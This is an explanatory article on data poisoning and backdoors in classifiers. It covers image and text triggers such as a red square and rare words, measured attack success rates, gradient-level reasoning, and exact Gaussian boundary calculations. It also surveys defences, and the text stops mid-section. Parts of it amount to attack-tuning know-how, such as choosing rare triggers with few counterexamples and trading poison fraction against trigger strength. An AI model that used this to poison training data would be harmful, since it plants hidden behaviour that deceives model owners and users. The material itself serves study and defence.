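# How poisoned training data teaches a classifier false associations and distorts its decision boundary

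## What a classifier learns, and what a poisoner can change

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. It might label photographs by the animal or vehicle in them, or film reviews as positive or negative. Engineers collect labeled examples, and a training procedure searches for a rule that reproduces the labels. In a data poisoning attack, someone adds training examples or alters existing ones so that the trained model errs in a way the attacker wants.

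### Scores, margins and the decision boundary

A classifier works by scoring. It takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and computes one number for every label on the list. The label with the highest number is the prediction. How the input turns into scores depends on the model's parameters, which in a neural network can run to millions of adjustable numbers, and training means choosing those parameters. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, state the usual procedure as a minimisation. Written as an average, it is:

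minimise over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ L(F(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here θ denotes the model's parameters, F(xᵢ; θ) its output on the i-th of n training examples, and yᵢ the label given for that example. The loss L is small when the given label scores well above the others and large when another label scores higher. The formula doesn't include the reason for a label, so a mislabelled example affects the parameters in the same way as a correctly labelled one. The model can learn any rule that lowers the average loss, whether or not a person would recognise it as a solution to the task.

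Suppose a trained network scores a photograph of a horse at 6.0 for "horse", 4.5 for "dog" and less for everything else. A label's margin is its score minus the highest score among the other labels, so "horse" has a margin of 1.5 and "dog" a margin of −1.5. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) uses this margin to define the decision boundary. The model predicts a label exactly when that label's margin is positive, and the boundary is the set of inputs where the margin is zero. At least two labels must therefore tie for first place, a condition that the definition in *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary* (2022) makes explicit, so a photograph on which "truck" and "ship" tie for eighth place is not on the boundary.

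From here on, "margin" means the lead in score. Many papers, including that of Xu and colleagues, also use the word for the distance from an input to the boundary, measured in pixels or whatever else the input consists of. An input with a large lead in score can still be close to the boundary if the scores change steeply around it, because a small change to the image can then erase the lead. A poisoner tries to produce this steepness.

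A feature is a property that an input either has or lacks. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) treats it as a function that returns 1 or 0, for instance 1 if a photograph contains cat ears. A feature is spurious if it goes with a label in the training data but has no bearing on the true label. The standard example, also used in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), is a set of bird photographs in which waterbirds mostly appear against water and landbirds against land. A model can reach high training accuracy by using the background, but it then fails on a landbird photographed in front of a lake. Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task. If the task were to sort the same photographs by habitat, the background would be relevant and the model should ignore the bird.

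Most spurious features get into a dataset by accident, for example when a photographer who signs his pictures contributes only photos of waterbirds. A trigger is a spurious feature that a poisoner adds on purpose.

### A red square and a meaningless word

The image example comes from Khaddaj and colleagues, who used CIFAR-10, a research collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training. They added a small red square to a random 1% of the training photographs, about 500, and labelled all of them as a single class. That label was already correct for roughly fifty of them. In their illustration of the attack, the class is "dog". After training, the model still labels an ordinary photograph of a horse "horse", but it labels the same photograph "dog" when the red square is added.

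*Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives a text example in which the poisoner takes positive comments such as "this movie is tasteful", inserts the word "mb" and labels them negative. Hardly anyone writes "mb" in a film review, so nearly all the training sentences that contain it are poisoned, and close to 100% of them are labelled negative. One of the datasets used in the paper is SST-2, a standard collection of sentences from film reviews, with 67,349 for training. Poisoning the same 1% of the whole training set would take about 670 sentences.

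The word comes from *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020), which used five rare strings as triggers ("cf", "mn", "bb", "tq" and "mb"). The attacker in that paper changed the model's parameters as well as its training data, but the reason for choosing rare words also applies when only the data is poisoned. A common word such as "the" would activate the attack in ordinary sentences, and someone would notice.

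In these examples, "dog" and "negative" are the target labels, the labels the poisoner wants the trigger to produce. The backdoor is the model's learned behaviour of predicting the target label whenever the trigger is present and predicting normally otherwise. Two quantities appear often in the research. The poison fraction is the share of training examples that the poisoner injected or altered, here 1%. Trigger strength is the size of the change that the trigger makes to an input, so a bright square is stronger than a faint one. The model learns to associate the square with the target label because using the square lowers the loss on those 500 photographs.

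### What the poisoner controls

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology report of the US standards institute NIST, defines data poisoning by the attacker's ability to insert or modify a subset of the training examples. It classifies attacks on the model's parameters and on the source code separately. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (Chakraborty, Alam and colleagues, 2018) ranks attackers by what they can change. The weakest can only inject new examples, a stronger attacker can modify the existing data, and the strongest can tamper with the learning algorithm. In the two running examples, the poisoner adds or alters data but does not change the training code. The model's owner chooses the network, runs the training and tests the result.

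Outsiders can get examples into a training set fairly easily. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, point out that attackers usually cannot access an existing database but can often supply new data to it, since security firms collect malware for training from web repositories and decoy machines. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, add that many organisations cannot afford to gather and label their own data, so they take it from outside sources they cannot check. Cinà and colleagues treat outsourced training as a separate case because the attacker runs the whole procedure and hands over a finished model.

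Attackers also differ in whether they control the labels. In current usage, as given in *LoRA as Oracle* (2026), poison is dirty-label when the attacker replaces the original label with the target label, and clean-label when the original, correct label stays. A ship with a red square and the label "dog" is dirty-label poison, while a dog with the same square and label is clean-label poison. The restriction to correct labels is realistic wherever the attacker doesn't assign the labels. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of malware collections, where anyone can submit a file but antivirus software labels it. They also note that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples than dirty-label ones.

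### Three aims, and where they came from

Poisoners with the same access can have quite different aims. The crudest is to lower accuracy across the board, and the simplest way to do that is to give training examples wrong labels at random, which shifts the boundary for everyone. If this were done successfully to the photographs, the owner's classifier would confuse horses, ships and frogs more often than it otherwise would.

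Targeted poisoning aims to make the classifier mislabel particular inputs that the attacker has chosen in advance. For example, an attacker might want one specific photograph of a horse to be classified as "dog" while other horses are still classified correctly. The attacker does not need to alter that photograph when the classifier is used, because the poisoned training data has already changed how the classifier labels it.

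A backdoor is more flexible, since the attacker can use it on inputs that did not exist when the model was trained. But the attacker has to act twice, first planting the square in the training data and later putting it on the picture. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control over both training data and test data.

The research took up these aims roughly in that order. Vassilev and colleagues date the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generates signatures of computer worms, and the next major one to 2008, against a spam filter. Both degraded the whole system. In 2012 Biggio and colleagues turned to support vector machines, classifiers that place the boundary to leave the widest possible gap between two classes. They trained one to tell two handwritten digits apart, using 100 examples from the MNIST collection,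 and computed the single extra example that would do the most damage. In the runs they show, that example raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%, though their attacker knew the training data and the learning algorithm. Patch triggers in neural networks followed in 2017, when Gu and colleagues studied what a dishonest contractor could do if put in charge of training. They made a digit classifier respond to one bright pixel in the corner, and a street-sign detector label over 90% of stop signs as speed limits when the image carried a yellow square. A real sticky note on a stop sign near their office had the same effect. Later that year Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, studied an attacker with less access, who knew neither the model nor the rest of the training data and could only add examples. Adding about 50 to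 a face-recognition training set of some 600,000 gave an attack success rate above 90%.

### Two numbers for one model

Two measurements describe a model with a backdoor. Clean accuracy is its accuracy on unaltered test inputs. Attack success rate is the share of test inputs from other classes to which the model gives the target label when the trigger is added. The invented figures below are for the red-square model and its clean twin, a model trained the same way on the same data without the poison. The test set has 10,000 photographs, including 1,000 of dogs.

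| Test | Clean twin | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs with the correct prediction (of 10,000) | 9,400 (94.0%) | 9,390 (93.9%) |
| Unaltered photographs of other classes with the prediction "dog" (of 9,000) | 90 (1.0%) | 92 (1.0%) |
| The same 9,000 with the red square, prediction "dog" | 99 (1.1%) | 8,730 (97.0%) |

The first row gives clean accuracy and the last gives the attack success rate. The last row leaves out real dogs because a model labels most of them "dog" with or without a backdoor, and counting them would give even the clean twin a success rate of about 10%. An attack success rate is meaningful only when compared with the rate for an unpoisoned model like the twin, which sometimes gives the target label by mistake. When Kurita and colleagues inserted their trigger words into reviews in 2020, their unpoisoned model gave the target label to 4.2% of them.

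Measured results look much like the invented ones. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusaqer, 2026) compares random label errors with a trigger on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format. It uses 8,000 training images from each and three classifiers much simpler than a neural network. The first attack gave wrong labels to 5%, 10% or 20% of the training set. The second used the same poison fractions but stamped a white 3 × 3 pixel square into the corner of images from classes other than 0 and labelled them all as class 0.

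Wrong labels on 20% of the MNIST training images lowered the clean accuracy of logistic regression, a classifier that adds up weighted pixel values, from 90.1% to 83.0%. With the white square on the same share of images, clean accuracy was 89.8% and the attack success rate was 98.8%. Across all models, datasets and fractions, the success rate ranged from 96.7% to 100%. The trigger lowered clean accuracy by at most 3.3 percentage points, for a linear support vector machine on the clothing pictures at the highest fraction.

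The random forest, which takes a vote among 100 decision trees, is unusual. Random label errors never lowered its accuracy by more than 0.75 points so, contrary to the common view, this kind of poisoning does not always show up in ordinary accuracy figures. Yet the backdoor trigger succeeded at least 99.2% of the time in every test, so resistance to mislabelled data evidently does not protect a model against a backdoor. Khan and Abusaqer used a single random seed, so differences of a few tenths of a point in their results mean little, but the choice of seed does not explain a success rate near 100%.

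### Why clean accuracy is silent about a trigger

Changing a classifier's output only on images that contain the red square does not affect its predictions on a test set without the square, so its clean accuracy stays the same. A model that ignores the square and one that always responds to it can therefore have the same score. Gu and colleagues checked that the corner they used was dark in every ordinary MNIST image, so no clean image could trigger the backdoor by chance. They concluded that a validation set of clean images cannot reveal the attack by itself.

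In actual training, unlike in this thought experiment, poisoned examples can also change predictions on inputs without the trigger, though often only slightly. In the 2017 digit experiments with a one-pixel trigger, the error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points and in some cases fell. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020), where the trigger was the title of a James Bond film and the target label was "positive", accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 94.8% to 94.7% at worst. Such a small drop is hard for the model's owner to detect, because they have no matching model trained on clean data for comparison, and retraining with a different random seed can easily change accuracy by a tenth of a point.

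A careless poisoner can noticeably lower clean accuracy by choosing a trigger that occurs in ordinary inputs or by poisoning a large part of the data. Gu and colleagues found that the clean error rose as the share of triggered images grew. But a drop in clean accuracy has many possible causes, including sloppy labelling, so the owner can't infer from it that a red square is acting as a trigger. The owner could settle the question by measuring the attack success rate, but would need to know the trigger to do so.

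## How training turns a few injected examples into a learned association

A network trained on the red-square photographs learns its backdoor through many small corrections. The training procedure takes a batch of examples, often 128, and computes the gradient, which lists how much the loss on the batch would change if each parameter rose slightly. It then moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss and goes on to the next batch. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch, and image classifiers usually train for a hundred or more.

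### Many small pushes in one direction

One poisoned photograph shows a horse with the red square and is labelled "dog". A network that already recognises horses gives "horse" a high score here, so the loss and the resulting correction are both large. Treating manes and hooves as evidence for "dog" would make the network misclassify the other 4,950 or so horses in the training set. A network with millions of parameters could instead memorise the photograph by some peculiarity, such as a fence post in the background, but that would not help with the next poisoned photograph, which shows a frog. The red square appears in both photographs, so associating it with "dog" reduces the loss on both.

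About 450 of the 500 poisoned photographs show something other than a dog, and each of them pushes up the weight that links the square to "dog". Together they push about 450 times as hard as one. If a property varies by chance from picture to picture, such as whether the upper left corner is lighter or darker than average, about half the pushes raise its weight and half lower it. The 450 pushes then typically leave a remainder of about 21, the square root of 450. Pushes from clean examples cancel only in part, because real content is not random. Dogs share snouts and ears, for instance, which is how a network learns to recognise them.

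In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that in deep networks the gradients of N poisoned examples add up to roughly N times the gradient of the trigger, while those of varied clean content partly cancel. They offer this sum as an approximation and do not measure it directly. The closest measurement comes from *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences. It computes a signal-to-noise ratio for each parameter by dividing the squared average of the gradient over a set of examples by its variance. A high ratio means that the examples' gradients consistently push the parameter in the same direction.

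The test used CIFAR-10 and a trigger pattern blended faintly into the whole image. Poisoned examples had a much higher ratio than clean ones at every poison fraction and trigger strength, especially in the early epochs, and their gradients were also larger. Both differences remained when only 0.1% of the training set (50 images) was poisoned, but the combined gradient of those images was too weak to dominate the updates, so agreement among poisoned examples doesn't make up for having very few of them.

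### A worked example with one adjustable weight

The arithmetic is simplest if only one number can change. Suppose there are two labels, and the content of every poisoned example counts 4 points against the target label. The trigger adds b points in favour of it, and training can adjust b. The target label's margin is then b − 4, and the usual loss for a two-label classifier, the logistic loss, is:

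loss = log(1 + e^(4 − b))

The pull on b is the rate at which the loss falls as b increases. It equals 1/(1 + e^(b − 4)), which is also the probability the model still assigns to the other label.

| Trigger weight b | Margin of the target label | Loss per poisoned example | Pull on b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 4.02 | 0.98 |
| 2 | −2 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
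| 8 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

The pull starts close to its maximum of 1, halves by the time the example reaches the decision boundary, and fades quickly beyond it. With very small training steps, b takes more than twelve times as long to reach 8 as to reach 4. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) describes the same fading in a more general model, where the gradient along the trigger vanishes once the poisoned examples are far on the target side.

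The pull would be much weaker if the labels were right. When the content counts 4 points for the target label, the model already predicts that label, and the pull at b = 0 is 0.018, about 1/55 of the value in the table. *Wicked Oddities* (2024) gives this as the reason dirty-label attacks need fewer examples: the image's existing features cannot account for the new label, so the model comes to rely on the trigger. When the same study put triggers on target-class examples that are hard for a model to recognise, the attack success rate rose, as expected from this explanation.

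In the example so far, nothing stops b from rising for ever, if ever more slowly. Real training usually includes a penalty on large weights. Let the penalty be (λ/2)b², where λ sets its strength, and let the poison fraction be 0.01 of the whole set. No clean example contains the trigger, so the other 99% of the data has no effect on b. Training minimises

0.01 · log(1 + e^(4 − b)) + (λ/2)b²

and comes to rest where the pull from the poisoned examples balances the penalty:

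0.01 / (1 + e^(b − 4)) = λb

With λ = 0.0001, b stops growing at about 6.64, so the trigger outweighs the content by 2.64 points and the prediction changes to the target label. With λ = 0.005, b stops at 1.8, which leaves the target label 2.2 points behind. The model has learned an association in both cases, but in the second it is too weak to change the prediction on such an input, so the attack success rate would be zero.

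The dividing line is at b = 4, where the pull is 0.5, so the balance requires 0.01 × 0.5 = 4λ, or λ = 0.00125. More generally, for a poison fraction p and content score c, the trigger outweighs the content when p > 2λc. Doubling either the penalty or how strongly the content counts against the target label therefore doubles the poison fraction needed. Deep networks have many weights that can respond to a trigger, and penalties affect them in less simple ways, so the formula gives the direction of the effect but not a usable threshold for a real model.

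### Why counterexamples matter more than the number of poisons

The training set may also contain correctly labeled examples that carry the trigger. Their content also counts 4 points against the target label, but they push b down because any weight on the trigger raises their loss. With as many of these counterexamples as poisoned examples and no penalty, b settles at 4. This cancels the 4 points from the content and puts both kinds of example exactly on the boundary, where the model gives each label a probability of one half.

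With k counterexamples for every poisoned example, b settles at 4 − log k. One counterexample per hundred poisoned examples leaves b at 8.6, so the backdoor works reliably. Ten counterexamples per poisoned example lower b to 1.7, and the trigger fails. At a given ratio, the total number of poisoned examples does not affect b, because the model reproduces the share of triggered examples that carry the target label. Training on 500 poisoned examples and 500 counterexamples gives the same b as training on five of each.

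A rare trigger word like "mb" has almost no counterexamples. If it already appeared in 6,700 correctly labeled positive reviews, adding 670 poisoned ones would leave the trigger weight b at 1.7, and the classifier would still label a review with 4 points of positive content as positive. Choosing a rarer word would help the poisoner more than doubling the number of poisoned reviews, which would raise b by only 0.7.

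The number of poisoned examples still matters because a penalty sets a minimum, as above, and because training time is limited. In this example, the trigger's score rises at a rate proportional to the poison fraction, so bringing an input to the boundary with a tenth of the poison takes ten times as many steps. The rate also grows with the square of the trigger strength, because doubling the strength doubles both the gradient on the trigger's weight and the effect of each weight change on the score.

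### What clean examples without the trigger contribute

The worked example holds the content at 4 points. In a real network, training can also change how much the content counts, and Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) show in *Homeopathic Learning* how much this affects the result. They took a small network that could already read handwritten digits and trained it further on 500 poisoned images of the digits zero to four, each with a white patch in one corner and the label 7, along with 2,000 ordinary images of fives, sixes, eights and nines. Afterwards, the patch made the network classify almost every test image of a zero to four as a 7, but only 9.8% of fives, sixes, eights and nines.

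They then added 9,000 clean zeros to fours with correct labels. The rate on patched fives, sixes, eights and nines rose to 60.5%, while the model classified at most 0.3% of the images without the patch as 7. The clean data made the backdoor much stronger, but this effect depended on which digits were added. The same number of additional fives, sixes, eights and nines lowered the rate to 6.2%.

A second adjustable weight makes this less surprising. In the poisoned images the patch always appears with a low digit, so training pushes both equally towards 7. Suppose the patch starts at 0 and the low-digit content at −4, and both move at the same speed. The poisoned images then reach the boundary when the patch counts 2 and the content −2. A patched 8 is still 2 points short, because its own content still counts −4. But clean images of zeros to fours push the low-digit content back towards −4.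 Only the patch can then make up the difference, and once it counts 4 or more, it is also enough for a patched 8.

Clarke and colleagues express the idea in a formula, which they derive from a regression with a penalty on large coefficients:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

L is the share of the poisoned behaviour that occurs when the trigger appears without the content that accompanied it in training. n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar the clean content is to the poisoned content, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The constants a and c represent how strongly the penalty holds back the content and the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an L of 0.03, and adding 100,000 clean examples of the same kind raises it to 0.76. The formula is a hypothesis about the mechanism,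 and it does not allow for one result in the paper, where a language model learned the association from 50,000 poisoned examples without any clean ones.

When a poisoner adds a square to a random 1% of CIFAR-10, every class still has about 4,950 photographs without it, so the model can contrast images with and without the square from the start. A lack of contrast is a bigger problem for someone who tests a suspicious batch by training on it alone. That test may find almost nothing, even though the same batch may produce a backdoor when a model trains on the full dataset.

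### Most triggers come early in training

If a larger poison fraction and a stronger trigger make the trigger weight rise faster, the loss on poisoned examples should fall sooner. Li, Koren and colleagues looked for this in deep networks in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021). They poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images with each of nine attacks and tracked the average loss on poisoned and clean images separately. In all nine runs, the loss on poisoned images fell much faster than the loss on clean images during the first few epochs, and in six it was almost zero after two. It fell fastest for the attacks with the highest success rates. When they used a patch on 1%, 5% and 10% of the training set, the loss fell sooner at the larger fractions. *BackdoorBench* confirmed both relations in 2024 with a different network, with an exception discussed below.

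Average losses make the gap between poisoned and clean examples look more useful for finding the poison than it is. Li and colleagues put a patch trigger on 10% of the training images, trained normally for 20 epochs, and then selected the 1% of images with the lowest loss. Only 26% of the selected images were poisoned on CIFAR-10 and 21% on a selection from ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, compared with 89% on a set of German traffic signs. A random selection would have contained 10%. After 20 epochs, the network had learned many clean images as well as the poisoned ones. When the researchers modified training to push the loss on any example back up once it fell below 0.5, only the poisoned examples stayed below that level, and every selected image was poisoned on all three datasets.

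When an attack keeps the correct labels, a low loss is even weaker evidence that the network has learned the trigger. The network can reach a low loss on a dog with a red square by recognising the dog.

The usual explanation for why the network learns the poison first is simplicity bias, the tendency of networks trained by gradient descent to pick up simple predictive features, such as a colour or a texture, before complicated ones. Frequency can't explain it, because the poison makes up only 10% of the training set. A network can detect a fixed red square with a few weights close to the input, whereas telling a dog from a cat in any pose and light takes several layers of features, each of which depends on the ones before it. A network that starts from random parameters has none of those features yet, so early in training the image's content has little effect on the prediction and the trigger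 easily outweighs it.

Tang, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Setting the Trap*, found direct evidence of this in text. They took RoBERTa, a language model already trained on large amounts of ordinary text, and poisoned 5% of the SST-2 film-review sentences with the meaningless word "bb". Then they froze the model and trained small classifiers on the output of individual layers. The classifiers for layers 1 and 4 had fitted the poisoned sentences by step 300, after seeing about a seventh of the training set, while their loss on clean sentences stayed much higher. The lower layers of such models mostly represent words and phrases, which is enough to spot "bb" but not to judge whether a review is favourable. A less obvious trigger, rewriting sentences in a biblical style, was also easy to detect from the lower layers.

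Zhu, Wang and colleagues added a short two-layer branch to a deep image network. The branch ran straight from the image to the final classifier, and they averaged its predictions with those of the deep network. During the first epochs, the short branch had a higher attack success rate and a lower clean accuracy than the deep network, so it had learned more of the trigger and less about the content. They also compared the size of the gradients that reached the outputs of the two branches. The ratio started at about 1 for both poisoned and clean images. Within six epochs, it rose above 20 for a patch trigger and above 1,000 for two other attacks, but stayed at about 1 for clean images.

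Simplicity explains only part of these ratios. The short branch contained an attention component, which emphasises conspicuous regions of an image, and Zhu, Wang and colleagues count this among the causes. Averaging the two branches' predictions also sends more of the gradient to whichever branch already gives the label the higher probability, so a small early lead grows by itself. This is a version of the fading pull in the worked example, because once one part of the network has reduced the loss on the poisoned images, little gradient remains for the rest. The lead was also temporary, since the researchers note that without further measures the deep branch eventually learns the trigger as well.

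A network that learns the trigger early still takes in the rest of the picture. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed six attacks through training by estimating the mutual information between the input and the network's last hidden layer, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. With a patch on 10% of the images of every class, the poisoned images quickly formed their own cluster in that layer. The cluster later split into smaller groups that reflected what the photographs showed. The layer also retained more information about these images than about clean ones, presumably because it represented both the patch and the content. In the worked example, the content still counts 4 points against the target label, but the trigger outweighs it.

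A pattern blended into the whole image also produced a separate cluster early on, but here the network kept very little information about the content underneath. Liu and colleagues had to add random noise inside the network to make their estimates meaningful, and their plots of the clusters compress hundreds of dimensions into two. The order of events is therefore better supported than any particular distance or value.

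### Triggers that come late

Several kinds of poison do not follow this pattern. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, one attack used slight image warping as its trigger. The warped images stayed mixed with clean images of their original classes early in training, and the network separated them only later. Another attack added a patch to correctly labelled images and distorted them slightly to make their content harder to recognise. These images began scattered among several classes and gradually merged with the target class. Li and colleagues had found in 2021 that three of their nine attacks took more than two epochs to reach a loss near zero. One of the three overlaid correctly labelled images with faint stripes, and the other two worked on the network's internal features.

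In *BackdoorBench*, the loss on images with a small patch fell more slowly than the loss on clean images, although Li and colleagues had found in 2021 that this kind of trigger was among those learned quickly. The likely reason is data augmentation, which randomly shifts, crops or flips training images, and which Li and colleagues had switched off for their attacks. A crop can remove a corner patch, and a patch that shifts position changes the network's weights less consistently. The networks in *BackdoorBench* still ended up with high attack success rates, so poisoning can work even when the network doesn't learn the trigger first. The trigger only has to keep reducing a loss that nothing else in the image can reduce, because the network has many epochs in which to learn it.

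Classifiers also learn the trigger more slowly when it does not determine the label by itself. In *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) put the same white square on 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images but varied the number of target labels. In the version with ten, they relabelled each poisoned image as the next class in the list, so aeroplanes became cars and the last class became the first. The loss on poisoned images dropped rapidly only when there was a single target label. With ten, it was higher than the loss on clean images.

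No fixed set of points for the square could produce that result. To turn aeroplanes into cars, the square would have to add more to "car" than to "aeroplane". To turn cars into birds, it would have to add more to "bird" than to "car", and so on through the list until it had to add more to "aeroplane" than to the last class. These requirements cannot all be met at once. The training updates to the square's direct link to any one label cancel out, and the network has to recognise the original class before it can apply the change. This makes the attack harder to learn. With 0.2% of the training set poisoned, the success rate was 87.8% with one target label, 50.7% with five and 43.8% with ten. The attack also defeats defences that look for examples whose loss falls rapidly.

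One exception concerns networks that have already learned a great deal. *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models* (Zhu, Qin and colleagues, 2022) found that RoBERTa, when trained on poisoned text, learned the actual task first and the trigger afterwards. This seems to conflict with the "bb" result, which involved the same language model and one of the same datasets, but Tang and colleagues had given their small classifiers only the lower layers, where the meaning of a sentence is hardly available. The full model can already represent that meaning before it is trained on the reviews. It probably needs only a small adjustment to sort favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, and most of the training examples push towards that adjustment, while relatively few push towards the trigger.

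If a model learns the trigger after the main task, limiting training should keep it from learning the trigger. Zhu, Qin and colleagues tried fewer epochs, smaller steps and a tight restriction on how the parameters could change. On SST-2 with a trigger word, tightening that restriction reduced the attack success rate from 97.15% to 8.11%, while clean accuracy fell only from 94.51% to 93.68%. Fewer epochs or smaller steps also worked in most cases, but they did little against a trigger that consisted of a changed sentence structure in news articles. The researchers suggest that the rewriting altered those texts so heavily that the model learned to recognise it almost as readily as the article's topic.

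## How the boundary moves in a case that can be solved exactly

A classifier's decision boundary can be written as a formula if the data and model are simple enough, but nobody can do this for a deep network. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) derives formulas for two classes whose examples form bell-shaped (Gaussian) clusters. We can use them to calculate how far the boundary moves and how strong a trigger the poisoner needs.

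In this example, each photograph of a horse or dog is a point on a plane. Its horizontal position x summarizes what the photograph shows. Horses scatter around x = 1.5 and dogs around x = −1.5, each with a standard deviation of 1. The vertical position t is unrelated to the animal, so both classes scatter around t = 0, also with a standard deviation of 1. The trigger moves a photograph straight up by a distance α, the trigger strength. The poisoner picks a fraction π of the horses at random, moves them up by α and labels them "dog". If the classes are equally large, π = 0.1 means that 5% of the training set is poisoned.

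The simplest model computes f = w₁x + w₂t + c and predicts "horse" when f is positive and "dog" when it is negative. Training sets w₁, w₂ and c to minimise the average of (f − y)², where y is 1 for the label "horse" and −1 for "dog". Seddik and Seddik assume unlimited training data, so chance does not affect the result. Without poison, the boundary is the vertical line x = 0. It lies 1.5 standard deviations from each centre, so the model classifies Φ(1.5) = 93.3% of each class correctly, where Φ(s) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point s standard deviations above its centre.

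### Label flipping pushes the boundary sideways

At α = 0 the poisoned horses look like all the others, and the attack is plain label flipping. Nothing on the sheet separates the wrong labels from the right ones. The boundary stays vertical and moves into the horses, to

x = π(1 + S²) / ((1 − π)S)

where S is the distance of 1.5 between each centre and the original boundary. The model needs x to tell the animals apart, so any shift in this direction changes predictions on clean photographs.

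| π | Boundary at x = | Horses correct | Dogs correct | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 93.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 93.0% | 93.6% | 93.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 89.6% | 95.9% | 92.8% |
| 0.3 | 0.93 | 71.6% | 99.2% | 85.4% |

For small π, accuracy on dogs rises by almost exactly as much as accuracy on horses falls. The overall loss of accuracy is therefore roughly proportional to π², and raising π from 0.01 to 0.1 multiplies it by about 120. An owner who checks only overall accuracy would miss a modest amount of flipping that is obvious from the accuracy on horses.

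Flipping labels at the same rate in both classes changes the boundary even less. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (2018) considers linear discriminant analysis, another method of fitting a straight boundary to Gaussian clusters. With unlimited data, the fitted boundary stays parallel to the best possible one at any flip rate below one half. If the classes are equally large, symmetry also keeps it midway between the clusters.

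This seems to contradict the digit experiments of Khan and Abusager, where random wrong labels on 10% of the MNIST training set lowered logistic regression's clean accuracy by 4.2 points. Limited data probably explains most of the difference. They had 8,000 images of 784 pixels each, and wrong labels make the fitted weights noisier even when they don't shift the boundary in any particular direction. *High-dimensional Learning with Noisy Labels* (2024) derives such an effect for data with about as many dimensions as examples, where label noise increases the variance of the scores even for a classifier that corrects for the known flip rates.

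### A trigger tilts it

When α is greater than zero, the poisoned horses sit above the rest of the data. The model can now lower its loss on them by making w₂ negative, so that height counts against "horse". This tilts the boundary to the right. The higher a photograph lies on the sheet, the larger x must be for the prediction "horse". In Seddik and Seddik's solution, each step up moves the boundary to the right by

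slope = π(1 + 2S²)α / (S(2 + πα²))

For π = 0.1, their exact weights give the following results, with the same trigger strength in training and at test time.

| Trigger strength α | Slope | Horses correct | Overall clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 89.6% | 92.8% | 10.4% |
| 2 | 0.31 | 89.2% | 92.0% | 25.7% |
| 4.5 | 0.41 | 89.6% | 91.6% | 67.3% |
| 8 | 0.35 | 90.9% | 92.1% | 90.4% |
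| 30 | 0.12 | 92.6% | 93.2% | 98.3% |

For clean photographs, the boundary in the last row is nearly back where it would be without poison, crossing t = 0 at x = 0.04. But at a height of 30 it is at x = 3.6, well to the right of the horses, so almost every triggered horse gets the label "dog".

The middle rows are less favourable to the poisoner. A trigger of strength 4.5 lowers overall accuracy more than flipping the same labels without a trigger. This is because clean photographs also vary in height, and a steeply tilted boundary misclassifies some of them for that harmless variation. A trigger preserves clean accuracy only if it is large compared with the natural scatter in its direction.

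Seddik and Seddik prove that clean accuracy changes only at second order in π, whatever the strength. As with flipping, the first-order changes for the two classes are equal and opposite, so they cancel. The coefficient of π² does depend on the strength, which is how overall clean accuracy can fall to 91.6% at π = 0.1. The result applies to the average over both classes, so a defender who tracks each class separately may still find a first-order change.

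### Why a tenth of the poison needs a trigger three times as strong

While the trigger is still weak, the slope grows in proportion to πα. A triggered horse sits at height α, so the boundary at that height has moved by the slope times α, which is proportional to πα². The poisoner can obtain the same shift with less poison by using a stronger trigger. When π is very small and α large, the success rate depends on the two only through e = πα²:

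success = Φ(−S + ((1 + 2S²)/S) · e/(e + 2))

At e = 0 the success rate is Φ(−1.5), or 6.7%, which is the ordinary error rate on horses. A success rate of 90% requires e = 6.29, and therefore a trigger strength of √(6.29/π). This is 25 standard deviations when 1% of the horses are poisoned and 251 when 0.01% are. The required strength is proportional to π^(−1/2), so an attacker who poisons a hundredth as many horses needs a trigger ten times as strong.

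This law applies to any model that fits only the final weights on top of fixed features. Most neural networks also adjust their internal features to fit the data during training, which is called feature learning.

### A learned feature bends the boundary

The smallest model with a feature to learn adds one term to the score:

f = w₁x + w₂t + c + (β/2)t²

The new term comes from a neuron that measures how far an input lies along some direction and squares the result. In the sheet-of-paper picture, that direction is the vertical, the direction of the trigger. A neuron with a fixed random direction would be of little use, because in d dimensions its squared overlap with the trigger averages only 1/d of the maximum. Even a small digit image has 784 dimensions, so training has to turn the neuron towards the trigger.

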